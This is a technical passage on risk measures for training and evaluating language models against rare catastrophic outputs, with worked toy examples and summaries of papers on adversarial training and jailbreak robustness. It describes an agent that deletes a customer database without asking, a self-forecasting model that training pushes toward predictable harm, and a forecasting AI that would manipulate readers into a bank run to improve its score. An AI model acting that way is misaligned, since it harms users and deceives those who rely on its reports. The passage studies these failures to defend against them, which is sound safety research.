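In finance it is usually called the entropic risk measure. *Eliciting reference measures of law-invariant functionals* (2025) describes it, quantiles and the tail average as arguably the three most popular families of one-parameter risk measures.

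Unlike the tail average, it is elicitable on its own whenever the expectation is finite. Take the score

$$S(r,y) = r + \frac{e^{\lambda(y-r)}}{\lambda}.$$

The derivative of the expected score with respect to $r$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda r}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda Y}]$, which is zero only at $r = R_\lambda$. The expected score is strictly convex in $r$, so this point is its unique minimum.

To compare $R_\lambda$ with the upper endpoint $M$, suppose that the worst cost has probability $p$. The worst output alone contributes $p\,e^{\lambda M}$ to the expectation, and the whole expectation cannot exceed $e^{\lambda M}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

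$$M - \frac{\log(1/p)}{\lambda} \le R_\lambda \le M.$$

If the worst output has a probability of one in a million, $\log(1/p)$ is about 13.8, so the gap is at most $13.8/\lambda$ and approaches zero as $\lambda$ grows. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) proves the corresponding limit for payoffs, where the worst outcome is the lowest payoff.

The table shows the exponential cost of the toy agent and its two earlier variants, one in which the database deletion (output D) is ten times as likely and one in which it never happens.

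| $\lambda$ | Original | D ten times as likely | D removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.207 | 0.362 | 0.190 |
| 0.001 | 22.0 | 199 | 0.191 |
| 0.01 | 8,618 | 8,849 | 0.195 |
| 0.1 | 9,862 | 9,885 | 0.263 |

At $\lambda = 0.0001$ the exponential cost is close to the mean, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ it is close to the upper endpoint for the two agents that can delete the database. Unlike the upper endpoint, it still changes with the probability of a deletion. To guarantee that the exponential cost is within 100 of the upper endpoint when a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million probability, a developer needs a $\lambda$ of about 0.138. Each $\lambda$ defines a different elicitable feature, and the upper endpoint is only the limit of these features as $\lambda$ grows, so this result is consistent with the impossibility theorems.

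Finite data again causes problems. If the current report is 0 and $\lambda = 0.01$, a single database deletion produces a gradient of about $10^{43}$. Estimates from samples are also usually too low. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) proves that the sample estimate converges to the true value, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size. But in small samples the logarithm pulls the average estimate below the true value.

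This bias is very large for the toy agent. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the true value is 8,618, but the estimate from a sample of a thousand runs averages only about 9.5 over many such samples. The estimate is almost always near 0.2, and it is about 9,309 in the roughly one sample in a thousand that contains a single deletion.

### The worst prompt

The right prompt can make a model's worst outputs common, even if they are otherwise rare. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) studies this by treating a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Prompt text that the badly behaved part is more likely to produce raises that part's weight. If this weight starts at one in a million and each sentence of a prompt doubles the odds in favor of the badly behaved part, the two parts have about equal weight after 20 sentences.

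Within this framework, Wolf proves that some prompt can trigger any behavior that has a positive probability, and that longer prompts can trigger it more reliably. Wolf concludes that training which makes a harmful behavior rarer without eliminating it does not make a model safe against adversarial prompts. If the framework applied exactly to models that use a full softmax, no amount of training would make them safe against every prompt. But a real model need not behave like such a mixture, and a developer can limit the length of prompts.

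Training against bad prompts requires a different objective. Write $L_\theta(x)$ for the expected loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on the prompt $x$. Ordinary training minimizes the average of $L_\theta(x)$ over a distribution $P$ of prompts. *Minimax* training minimizes its highest value over a set $\mathcal{X}$ of prompts:

$$\min_\theta \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} L_\theta(x).$$

*Distributionally robust* training takes a middle course. It allows an imaginary opponent to change the mix of prompts, but only to a distribution $Q$ that is close to $P$:

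$$\min_\theta \max_{Q \text{ close to } P} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[L_\theta(x)].$$

Both objectives take the worst case over prompts but average over outputs. When the loss measures how bad the output is, a prompt on which the model causes a catastrophe once in a billion runs can still have a low $L_\theta(x)$.

Nobody can check every prompt, so developers use *adversarial training*, which alternates between searching for prompts on which the model does badly and training on them. In the common version that *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes, developers search for the small change to each training prompt that raises the loss most, then train the model to reduce the average loss on the changed prompts. A model can do well on this average and still fail on prompts unlike any in the training set. According to the paper, existing methods do not address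 this problem.

Another version trains the attacker as well. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) sets up a game in which an attacker writes prompts, a defender answers them, and a reward model rates the answers. The paper proves that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, the defender's answer to every prompt receives a rating that counts as safe. The argument is that otherwise the attacker would use a prompt that drew an unsafe answer, and the defender would then do better by refusing. But a training run may never reach an equilibrium, and the guarantee depends on the reward model's accuracy. If the rating is an average over sampled answers, it can also count as safe when the defender gives unsafe answers on rare occasions.

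### What minimax training learns

Bailie and Derr (2025), in *Property Elicitation on Imprecise Probabilities*, extend elicitability theory to this kind of training. An analyst has a set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions, perhaps one for each kind of prompt, and must choose a single report $r$ that works reasonably well for all of them:

$$\min_r \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[S(r, Y)].$$

The minimax report is the best report for the distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ that is hardest to predict, meaning the one whose best report has the highest expected score. This theorem assumes a bounded score, finitely many outcomes, and a closed and convex set $\mathcal{P}$. The convexity assumption is not restrictive, because adding all mixtures to the set does not change the minimax report.

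For squared error, the lowest expected score is the variance, so minimax training finds the mean of the distribution with the highest variance. In an example from Bailie and Derr, an event can have any probability from 0 to 50%. The minimax report is 50%, since the variance $p(1-p)$ is highest there. If an agent's harm rate varied across prompts from 0.1% to 5%, the report would be 5%, the highest rate. But if the rates ranged from 0 to 90%, the report would be 50%, because outcomes are easier to predict at a harm rate of 90% than at 50%.

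The minimax report can be stranger when the amounts of damage differ. Suppose an agent always does damage of 10 when someone asks it to empty an archive, and does damage of 10,000 in 0.01% of runs on the earlier server request. Damage from the archive request has a mean of 10 and a variance of 0, while damage from the server request has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9,999. The minimax report is therefore 1, although the archive request does ten times as much damage on average. Raising the report to 10 would eliminate the error on the archive request but increase the highest expected squared error from 9,999 to 10,080.

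The exponential score behaves better because its lowest expected value is $R_\lambda + 1/\lambda$. The hardest distribution is therefore also the one with the highest exponential cost, and the minimax report equals that cost. Bailie and Derr state this result for costs with two possible values. It also holds for more values, because at every report $r$ the distribution with the highest $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda Y}]$ has the highest expected score. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the exponential cost is 10 for the archive request and 9,079 for the server request, so the minimax report is 9,079. An analyst worried about both rare outputs and bad prompts has good reason to prefer this score if the data contain the rare outputs.

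Minimax training does not make a non-elicitable feature elicitable. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains a single distribution, the minimax problem is an ordinary prediction problem, so the upper endpoint still cannot be elicited. The minimax report also does not show how much the distributions in the set differ. A report of 5% could come from harm rates that range from 0.1% to 5%, or from a harm rate of 5% on every prompt.

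### Experiments with adversarial training

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, was an early test of adversarial training for rare failures of language models. The researchers wanted a system that continues stories without ever introducing an injury to a character. One model wrote the continuations, and a classifier rejected those that seemed to contain an injury. The researchers trained the classifier in three rounds, adding examples that contractors wrote to fool it, automatic paraphrases of such examples, and examples that contractors wrote with a tool that suggested changes.

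Adversarial training roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The remaining failures tended to be less severe, but the researchers themselves could still construct examples with direct injuries.

Ordinary test data showed none of this improvement. Every version of the classifier, including the one without adversarial training, missed two or three of the 2,447 harmful continuations in a test set of about 100,000 examples. An evaluator who looked only at that test would have thought the original classifier was as good as the final one, although a contractor with the tool could fool the original in 13 minutes on average.

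*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined whether defenders can keep up with attackers who have more computing power. In every model studied, attacks on classification tasks improved faster than adversarial training could offset them. But the trend across model sizes suggested that larger models with adversarial training might eventually give defenders the advantage.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, tested whether adversarial training works better when it concentrates on the hardest prompts. They built on methods that attack a model by slightly changing its internal numerical representation of a prompt, which takes much less computation than searching for wording that elicits a harmful response. The loss on an attacked prompt is high when the model favors a harmful response over a safe one.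 The earlier methods average this loss over all training prompts, while the new method, WARDEN, uses a distributionally robust objective, which gives more weight to prompts with high loss.

WARDEN measures the distance between prompt distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(Q/P)$ under $Q$. If the opponent can move at most a distance $\rho$ from $P$, the highest average loss it can achieve is

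$$\min_{t > 0}\ \Big\{ t\rho + t \log \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[e^{L_\theta(x)/t}\big] \Big\}.$$

Apart from the term $t\rho$, this is the exponential cost with $\lambda = 1/t$, applied to losses on prompts instead of costs of outputs. (WARDEN also includes a small penalty to keep the calculation stable.) Training gives each prompt a weight proportional to $e^{L_\theta(x)/t}$. Two equally common prompts with losses of 1 and 3 have weights of 12% and 88% at $t = 1$, and 45% and 55% at $t = 10$.

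The researchers applied WARDEN to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested each model on 40 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, asked directly, through human-written attacks and through two kinds of automated attacks. They also tested whether the model still answered 40 harmless queries. Two of the existing methods are CAT, which also trains on ordinary requests to keep the model helpful, and CAPO, which does not. The results below are for the version of WARDEN that recalculates the best $t$ at every step.

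| Model and method | Attack success, average loss | Attack success, WARDEN | Harmless queries, average loss | Harmless queries, WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAPO | 0% | 0.1% | 85% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
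| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |

The improvement on Mistral-7B with CAPO is large, has little downside, and is the best evidence for the method. On Zephyr-7B, the attack success rate also fell by almost half, but the model's score on harmless queries fell by more than half, so some of the gain probably comes from the model refusing too much. The smaller improvements are hard to distinguish from noise. The change for Llama 3 8B comes mainly from one fewer successful direct request and two fewer successful automated attacks.

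Another version of WARDEN, which learns $t$ gradually, reduced attack success on Llama 3 8B with CAT to 0%, but the score on harmless queries fell to 65%. The 0% result also does not rule out a true success rate of several percent, since an attack that succeeds 7% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing on all 40 of 40 independent requests.

More emphasis on the worst prompts did not always help. On Mistral-7B, attack success was lowest at a distance of about $\rho = 0.1$ and rose at larger distances, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to training that concentrates on too few examples. At $\rho = 0.1$, the opponent can raise the weight of a group of prompts that makes up 1% of the data to about 8%, well short of a true worst case. When the researchers fixed the main component of $t$ in advance, attack success was 53.6% at one setting, worse than the 44.1% from simple averaging.

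WARDEN can only reweight attacks already in its training data. Zhang and colleagues note that it guarantees nothing about attacks that differ substantially from those.

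## Changing the behavior instead of predicting it

Elicitability matters much less for changing a model's behavior than for predicting it. In the simplest setting, a single policy minimizes the mean, the quantiles, the tail average and the upper endpoint at once.

### One output minimizes every feature

The expected cost of a policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim p}[c(o)] = \sum_o p(o)\,c(o),$$

is linear in the policy's probabilities. Moving a probability of 0.001 from an output that costs 10 to one that costs nothing lowers the mean by 0.01, whatever the other probabilities are. If nothing restrains the policy, such moves keep helping until only the outputs with the lowest cost remain. A real model would lose diversity in this way, which can be unwelcome even when the remaining output is harmless.

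Suppose each output has a fixed cost, and let $o^*$ be an output with the lowest cost. The mean, quantiles, tail average and maximum of the cost can never fall below $c(o^*)$, and they all equal $c(o^*)$ if the policy always produces $o^*$. This policy therefore minimizes all of them, whether or not they are elicitable.

The features still differ in what other policies they allow. The mean, the tail average and the maximum reach their minimum only if every output is as good as possible. The 0.95-quantile reaches its minimum once 95% of outputs are that good, even if the other 5% are catastrophes. The variance is worse still, since it is zero for any agent that always does the same thing, including one that always deletes the database.

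The choice of feature matters more when an output has random consequences. Suppose an agent can either ask an administrator before deleting a folder or delete it at once. Asking always gives a loss of 2 because it takes time. Deleting at once usually gives a loss of 0, but in one run in 10,000 the folder contains the customer database and the loss is 10,000.

| Feature | Ask first | Delete at once |
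|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 2 | 1 |
| 0.95-quantile | 2 | 0 |
| Tail average (worst 1%) | 2 | 100 |
| Maximum | 2 | 10,000 |

A developer who minimizes the mean or the quantile gets an agent that deletes immediately, while one who minimizes the tail average or the maximum gets an agent that asks first.

Limited capacity has a similar effect. Suppose a small model can learn to replace either C or D with A, but not both. Replacing C, the loss of an employee's work, lowers the toy agent's mean cost from 0.20 to 0.10, while replacing D, the loss of the database, lowers it only to 0.19. The maximum cost falls only if the model replaces D. Replacing C lowers the tail average more when $\alpha$ is above about 0.11%, and replacing D lowers it more when $\alpha$ is below that. A developer who chooses the tail average out of concern for the database, but sets $\alpha$ to 1%, would therefore train the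 model to avoid C instead of D.

Training that stops early also leaves some outputs more suppressed than others. If a softmax produces the toy agent's probabilities, the derivative of the mean cost with respect to an output's logit is $p(o)(c(o) - m)$, where $m$ is the mean cost. The derivative is about 0.098 for C and 0.010 for D, so gradient descent initially lowers C's logit about ten times as fast as D's.

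### What a KL penalty changes

Developers usually add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model. With the reward $r(o) = -c(o)$, they maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim p}[r(o)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where KL is again the average of $\log(p/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ under $p$, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. To find the best policy, define

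$$p^*(o) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)\, e^{r(o)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_o p_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)\, e^{r(o)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(o) = \beta \log\big(p^*(o)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)\big) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting it into the objective leaves

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*).$$

A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so $p^*$ is the unique optimum.

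This formula gives the reward gap needed to make a harmful output rare. Suppose all acceptable outputs have the same reward, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between that reward and the reward of a harmful output $h$. Training multiplies the odds of $h$ by $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$. Cutting the odds from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion requires $e^{-\Delta/\beta} = 10^{-6}$, or a gap of $\beta \log 10^6 \approx 13.8\beta$. Each further factor of ten requires another $2.3\beta$, and no finite gap brings the odds to zero.

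Such a gap is easy to obtain if rewards can be arbitrarily negative. But many developers take the reward from a classifier whose score lies between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1. Reducing the odds of an output by a factor of a million then requires a $\beta$ of at most 0.072, however terrible the output is. Training can also raise the odds by the same factor. If a reward model mistakenly scores a harmful output $13.8\beta$ above the acceptable ones, training raises its odds from 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000.

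Under a KL penalty, the choice of feature matters even when every output has a fixed cost. The next table shows the toy agent's best policies at $\beta = 10$ when the developer minimizes the sum of the penalty and a feature of the cost. The penalty uses the original agent as its reference.

| Output (cost) | Reference | Mean | 0.95-quantile | Tail average (worst 1%) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
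| A (0) | 0.9 | 0.914 | 0.95 | 0.999995 | 1 |
| B (1) | 0.09 | 0.083 | 0.045 | 0.000005 | 0 |
| C (10) | 0.009999 | 0.0037 | 0.0050 | practically 0 | 0 |
| D (10,000) | 0.000001 | practically 0 | 0.0000005 | practically 0 | 0 |

Minimizing the quantile gives the worst result. The quantile drops to 0 once A makes up 95% of outputs, and the smallest change that achieves this is halving the probability of everything else, so the agent still deletes the database once in two million runs. Minimizing the mean nearly eliminates D because D's loss is a thousand times $\beta$, but the agent still deletes an employee's work in 0.37% of runs.

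For the tail average, the best policy has the form

$$p(o) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(c(o) - a)_+}{\alpha\beta}\right),$$

where $a$ is the threshold at which the tail begins. Outputs below the threshold keep their relative probabilities. Above it, each additional unit of cost counts $1/\alpha$ times as much as it would for the mean. In the table the best threshold is 0, so every harmful output is above it.

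### Why the tail average can be trained

No score recovers the tail average from a single report, but a developer can still minimize it. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the tail average is itself a minimum over thresholds, so minimizing it over policies gives

$$\min_p\ \min_a\ \left\{ a + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{o \sim p}[(c(o)-a)_+]}{\alpha} \right\}.$$

A training run can lower this quantity by adjusting the policy and the threshold together. For a fixed threshold, the expression in braces is the mean of a modified cost, which ordinary reinforcement learning can minimize. A wrong threshold can only make the expression larger than the tail average, so if the expression is small, the tail average is small too.

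This does not work for every feature that has a score. Minimizing the pinball loss over the policy and the report together makes the agent predictable rather than lowering its quantile. For example, an agent that always deletes the database has a pinball loss of zero if the report is 10,000.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method, risk-averse RLHF. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, optimizes a policy using a reward model trained on human judgments.) At each step the model writes completions for a batch of prompts, and the algorithm updates the model using only the lowest-reward completions. A model trained only on its failures from the start would have little chance to learn what success looks like, so the method begins with a model already fine-tuned on good examples, uses whole batches at first,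 and then gradually shrinks the share it keeps to $\alpha$.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters, to complete movie reviews in a positive tone and to continue toxic comments without adding more toxicity. They also trained GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on the review task. The scores below are rewards, so higher is better.

| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
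|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Movie reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The improvement is consistent, although the scores for GPT-2 on movie reviews varied considerably between training runs and the GPT-J result comes from a single run. But the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary good text. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 on the reviews. In a comparison of settings, smaller values of $\alpha$ tended to give higher rewards and higher perplexity.

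These scores are a poor measure of rare outputs, however, because they average over completions of the most negative or toxic prompts instead of isolating the worst completions of each prompt. The training method also emphasizes bad prompts, since the lowest rewards in a batch often come from the hardest ones. Chaudhary and colleagues report that the risk-averse model did better than the ordinary one even over all prompts. If ordinary RLHF had fully maximized the average reward, no other policy could have beaten it on that measure. The gain may therefore come partly from incomplete training or from moving further from the reference model.

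Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, adjusted the policy and the threshold together, as in the formula above. Their model takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a user can make it more or less cautious without retraining. A second network predicts the threshold for each prompt and each $\alpha$. The objective subtracts each output's KL penalty from its reward before averaging the worst fraction of outputs separately for each prompt. Liu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, which need not be the best policy.

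Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, and they also tested Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For comparison, they trained separate models with Chaudhary and colleagues' method at fixed values of $\alpha$. The table gives the average reward of the worst 20% of outputs from Pythia-70M. They did not train any of the models at the 20% level.

| Task | No fine-tuning | Trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ | Trained at $\alpha = 0.9$ | One adjustable model |
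|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers (Safe-RLHF) | −2.83 | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
| Positive movie reviews (IMDB) | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Avoiding toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts) | −0.460 | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.105 |

The choice of $\alpha$ clearly matters for harmful answers and toxicity, where the differences are several times the variation between training runs. On movie reviews, the model trained at $\alpha = 0.9$ had a worse tail than the model without fine-tuning, but the variation between runs there was about 0.25, so the difference could be due to chance.

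Caution also did little harm to average performance. When Liu and colleagues measured scores on the worst 80% of outputs, which are close to the overall average, the model trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ still did better on harmful answers (9.14 against 8.74) and slightly better on toxicity. It did worse only on movie reviews (0.79 against 0.89). Most of these scores come from the same reward models that guided the training, so some of the gains could reflect weaknesses in those models. A separate language model also rated the adjustable model's outputs about as highly as those of models trained for each level, but the researchers did no human evaluation.

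The bigger limitation is the size of $\alpha$. Chaudhary and colleagues used values from 0.2 to 0.4 in their comparison of settings, and Liu and colleagues trained at 0.1 or above. A one-in-a-million failure is 100,000 times rarer than a one-in-ten event. If at least 90% of an agent's outputs have zero loss and the rest have positive loss, the tail average at $\alpha = 0.1$ is ten times the mean, because the worst tenth contains all the loss. Minimizing the tail average then gives the database no more weight relative to an employee's work than minimizing the mean does. With a separate KL penalty, it has the same effect as minimizing the mean with $\beta$ divided by ten.

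Setting $\alpha$ to one in a million would fix the objective, but with batches of a thousand outputs, only about one batch in a thousand would contain an output from the tail. Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, addresses this shortage by searching for harmful outputs.

### Tasks with many steps

An agent often takes many actions before its total loss is known. Developers can train on the total loss of complete runs, but it is often more efficient to work backward. *Dynamic programming* finds the best action in every situation at the last step, then at the step before, and so on, so it never has to compare complete plans. This works only if the best action in a given situation does not depend on how the agent got there or on what would have happened elsewhere.

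Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that very few features meet this requirement. For tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting of later costs, the only continuous features that dynamic programming can optimize exactly are the mean, the exponential cost, and features that rank policies the same way as one of these.

The proof uses two properties. First, mixing two cost distributions with the same third distribution must not reverse their order, because a choice may arise in only some runs. Second, adding the same amount to every cost must not reverse the order, because the agent may already have incurred costs. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that a continuous feature with the first property ranks distributions by the expected value of some function of the cost. Only linear and exponential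 functions also give the feature the second property.

The tail average, here the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes, fails the mixing condition. Suppose an agent can ask for confirmation, which has a loss of 1, or proceed, which has a loss of 10 with a probability of 6% and otherwise none. When the choice arises, the tail average is 1 for asking and 10 for proceeding, so an agent that plans only then would ask. But if the choice arises in only 6% of runs and all other runs have no loss, the tail average over all runs is 1 for asking and 0.72 for proceeding, so an agent that plans from the start would proceed. The 0.95-quantile reverses in the same way, since it is 1 for asking and 10 for proceeding when the choice arises, but 1 for asking and 0 for proceeding over all runs.

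The exponential cost avoids these reversals. Adding a constant $k$ to every cost multiplies $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda Y}]$ by $e^{\lambda k}$, and mixing distributions averages it. The lowest achievable exponential cost $V(x)$ from a situation $x$ onward therefore follows from the values at the next step:

$$V(x) = \min_{\text{action}}\ \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda (c + V(x'))}\big],$$

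where $c$ is the cost of the current step and $x'$ is the next situation. The exponential cost is also elicitable on its own, so it is unusually convenient for a developer who worries about severe outcomes and can handle its very large gradients.

Marthe and colleagues prove that estimating the full distribution of future costs does not increase the set of features that dynamic programming can optimize exactly, although it does allow approximate estimates of other features for a fixed policy. Their bound on the error in estimating the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes is proportional to $1/\alpha$, so it is 100,000 times larger for the worst millionth of outcomes than for the worst tenth.

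The theorem still allows training on the tail average. For a fixed threshold $a$, dynamic programming can minimize the expected excess of the total cost over $a$ if each situation includes the cost incurred so far. The developer can then search for the best threshold. Marthe and colleagues note that such methods take much more computation.

Another option is a *dynamic risk measure*, such as the nested tail average that Coache and colleagues used to keep an agent from abandoning its own plan. It satisfies a recursion by construction, but it can be far more cautious than the tail average of the total. Suppose each of two steps has an independent 10% chance of a penalty of 1. The tail average of the total penalty for $\alpha = 10\%$ is 1.1, because only 1% of runs have a total of 2. The nested version is 2, because it counts only the worst tenth of outcomes at each step.

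Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, compared the two approaches using agents that sell an option on four bank stocks for about $12 and trade the stocks every day for a year to limit their losses. Among agents trained for the worst 5% of outcomes, the one trained on the total loss had an average loss in that tail of $4.16 over the full year, compared with $4.84 to $5.37 for those trained on the nested measure. Over a two-month period, the order reversed, with $4.63 for the agent trained on the total and $3.58 to $3.68 for the nested-measure agents. The better objective depends on whether losses matter only at the end.

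Training on a smaller fraction of the worst outcomes gave worse results. The agent trained on the total loss for the worst 1% lost an average of $9.42 in that worst 1%, while the agent trained for the worst 5% lost an average of $5.26 there. Zhang and Godin suggest that the small number of tail samples made training unstable. Lowering $\alpha$ may therefore not be enough to train for one-in-a-million cases.

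The critic can also be wrong. Zhang and Godin trained critics with different scores for the quantile and tail average, all of them strictly consistent, so each score has the correct minimum. A critic with a logarithmic score estimated the nested risk of its policy at 137, while a separate critic trained on extra simulations estimated 150. Another, whose score flattens out for large losses, estimated 108 for a policy whose simulated risk was 154. A developer who relied on that estimate would have thought the policy much safer than it was.

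### Objectives for groups of outputs

A developer may care about a set of outputs together, for example whether at least one of several attempts solves a problem. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) study such objectives in *Poly-EPO* under the name *set reinforcement learning*. The model produces $n$ outputs for the same prompt, and a function $f(o_1, \dots, o_n)$ gives the whole group one reward. Unlike an ordinary objective, the expected group reward is a nonlinear polynomial in the policy's probabilities, so no fixed reward for single outputs has the same expectation as the group reward under every policy.

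The argument that one output is always best therefore no longer applies. If a group of two earns a reward when its outputs differ, the expected reward is $1 - \sum_o p(o)^2$, which is highest when all outputs are equally likely.

Sampling many separate groups would take a lot of compute, so Orney and colleagues draw $N$ outputs, more than the $n$ in a group, and form many overlapping groups from them. They compare each group's reward with the average over all groups. Each output's score is the average result of the groups that contain it, and an ordinary algorithm uses this score in place of the output's own reward. Up to a constant factor, the method gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Their own objective multiplies a group's average reward by the diversity of its reasoning strategies, as judged by a language model. On mathematical problems, it raised by up to 20% the chance that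 at least one of several attempts was correct.

For safety, a natural objective is the highest cost in the group. With groups of 100, the toy agent's expected highest cost is about 7.7, and database deletion accounts for 13% of it, compared with 5% of the mean. This objective therefore gives more weight to severe outputs without a threshold or a quantile, but only about one in 10,000 groups contains a database deletion. Multiplying reward by diversity needs more care because, as Orney and colleagues point out, an unsuccessful output can still receive a positive training signal if it is different enough. That helps a model explore mathematics, but a developer would not want to reinforce a new way of deleting a database.

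### When a model forecasts its own behavior

A more serious problem arises when the same model acts and forecasts the results. Suppose a model states the probability $q$ that its next action will do harm, and training minimizes the squared error between $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. If the true harm rate is $p$, the expected score is

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

An outside monitor can change only its forecast $q$, so it does best by reporting the harm rate $p$. A model that also controls its actions can change $p$. As with the rewards for stated confidence, an accurate forecast leaves an expected loss of $p(1-p)$, which is zero at harm rates of both 0% and 100%. Training therefore pushes the harm rate toward 0 if it is below one half and toward 1 if it is above. Log loss has the same flaw, because its expected value under an accurate forecast is also zero at both ends.

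A penalty for harm helps if it is large enough. Adding a penalty $\kappa p$ to the loss makes its slope $\kappa + 1 - 2p$. When $\kappa = 0.2$, training still raises harm rates that start above 60%, but when $\kappa \ge 1$, it lowers any harm rate that starts below 100%.

The gradient reveals where the problem comes from. If a model with parameters $\theta$ reports $q_\theta$ and produces the outcome $Y$ with probability $p_\theta(Y)$, then

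$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[S(q_\theta, Y)] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial q}\,\nabla_\theta q_\theta\right] + \mathbb{E}\big[S(q_\theta, Y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(Y)\big].$$

The first term improves the forecast, and the second makes the behavior easier to forecast. A developer can block the second term by treating the outcomes as fixed data. In reinforcement learning this takes deliberate effort. A language model may write its forecast and its action in the same output, and the usual algorithms apply the reward to every token. One solution is to train the forecast on recorded runs and reward the action separately. Training the forecast may still change the behavior as a side effect if both use the same parameters, but it no longer selects for predictable harm.

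Blocking the gradient does not stop forecasts from influencing the world through people who read them. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces a probability $q$, the true probability becomes

$$f(q) = q - \tfrac{3}{2}(q-0.1)(q-0.6)(q-0.9).$$

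A forecast $q$ is accurate if $f(q) = q$, so 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. Under squared error, however, the best forecast is 100%. Announcing it makes a bank run 94.6% likely and has an expected penalty of 0.054, while an honest forecast of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.09. An AI that fully optimized its score would therefore announce 100% and probably cause a run.

If the developer instead retrains the AI repeatedly on the outcomes of its past forecasts, without a gradient through $f$, the forecast becomes accurate. It settles at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above. This training doesn't reward the AI for steering its readers, but it also doesn't favor the better of the two accurate forecasts.

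Oesterheld and colleagues show that this conflict is general. For every strictly proper score, some readers respond so that the only accurate forecast does not get the best expected score, and under fairly mild assumptions the forecast that does is almost never accurate. With two possible outcomes and a limit on how strongly forecasts affect them, a suitable score can make the error as small as desired. With more than two outcomes, no score can guarantee this. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper scores can reward manipulation, and proposes combining scores with audits to prevent it.

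Another approach is to ask for forecasts that depend on what people do in response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that introduces social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. If distancing always prevents the cases and its absence always leads to them, any single probability the forecaster gives will be wrong. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it.

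Ordinary scores do not reliably elicit such conditional forecasts, because the forecaster can influence which action the decision maker chooses and may gain by steering them toward one with predictable results. One remedy, which *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces to work by Yiling Chen and colleagues, is for the decision maker to choose randomly, giving every action some chance. That would be reckless if one of the actions were deleting a database. Boeken and colleagues show that the decision maker can instead reward the forecaster according to how good the outcome is, plus a suitably scaled proper score.

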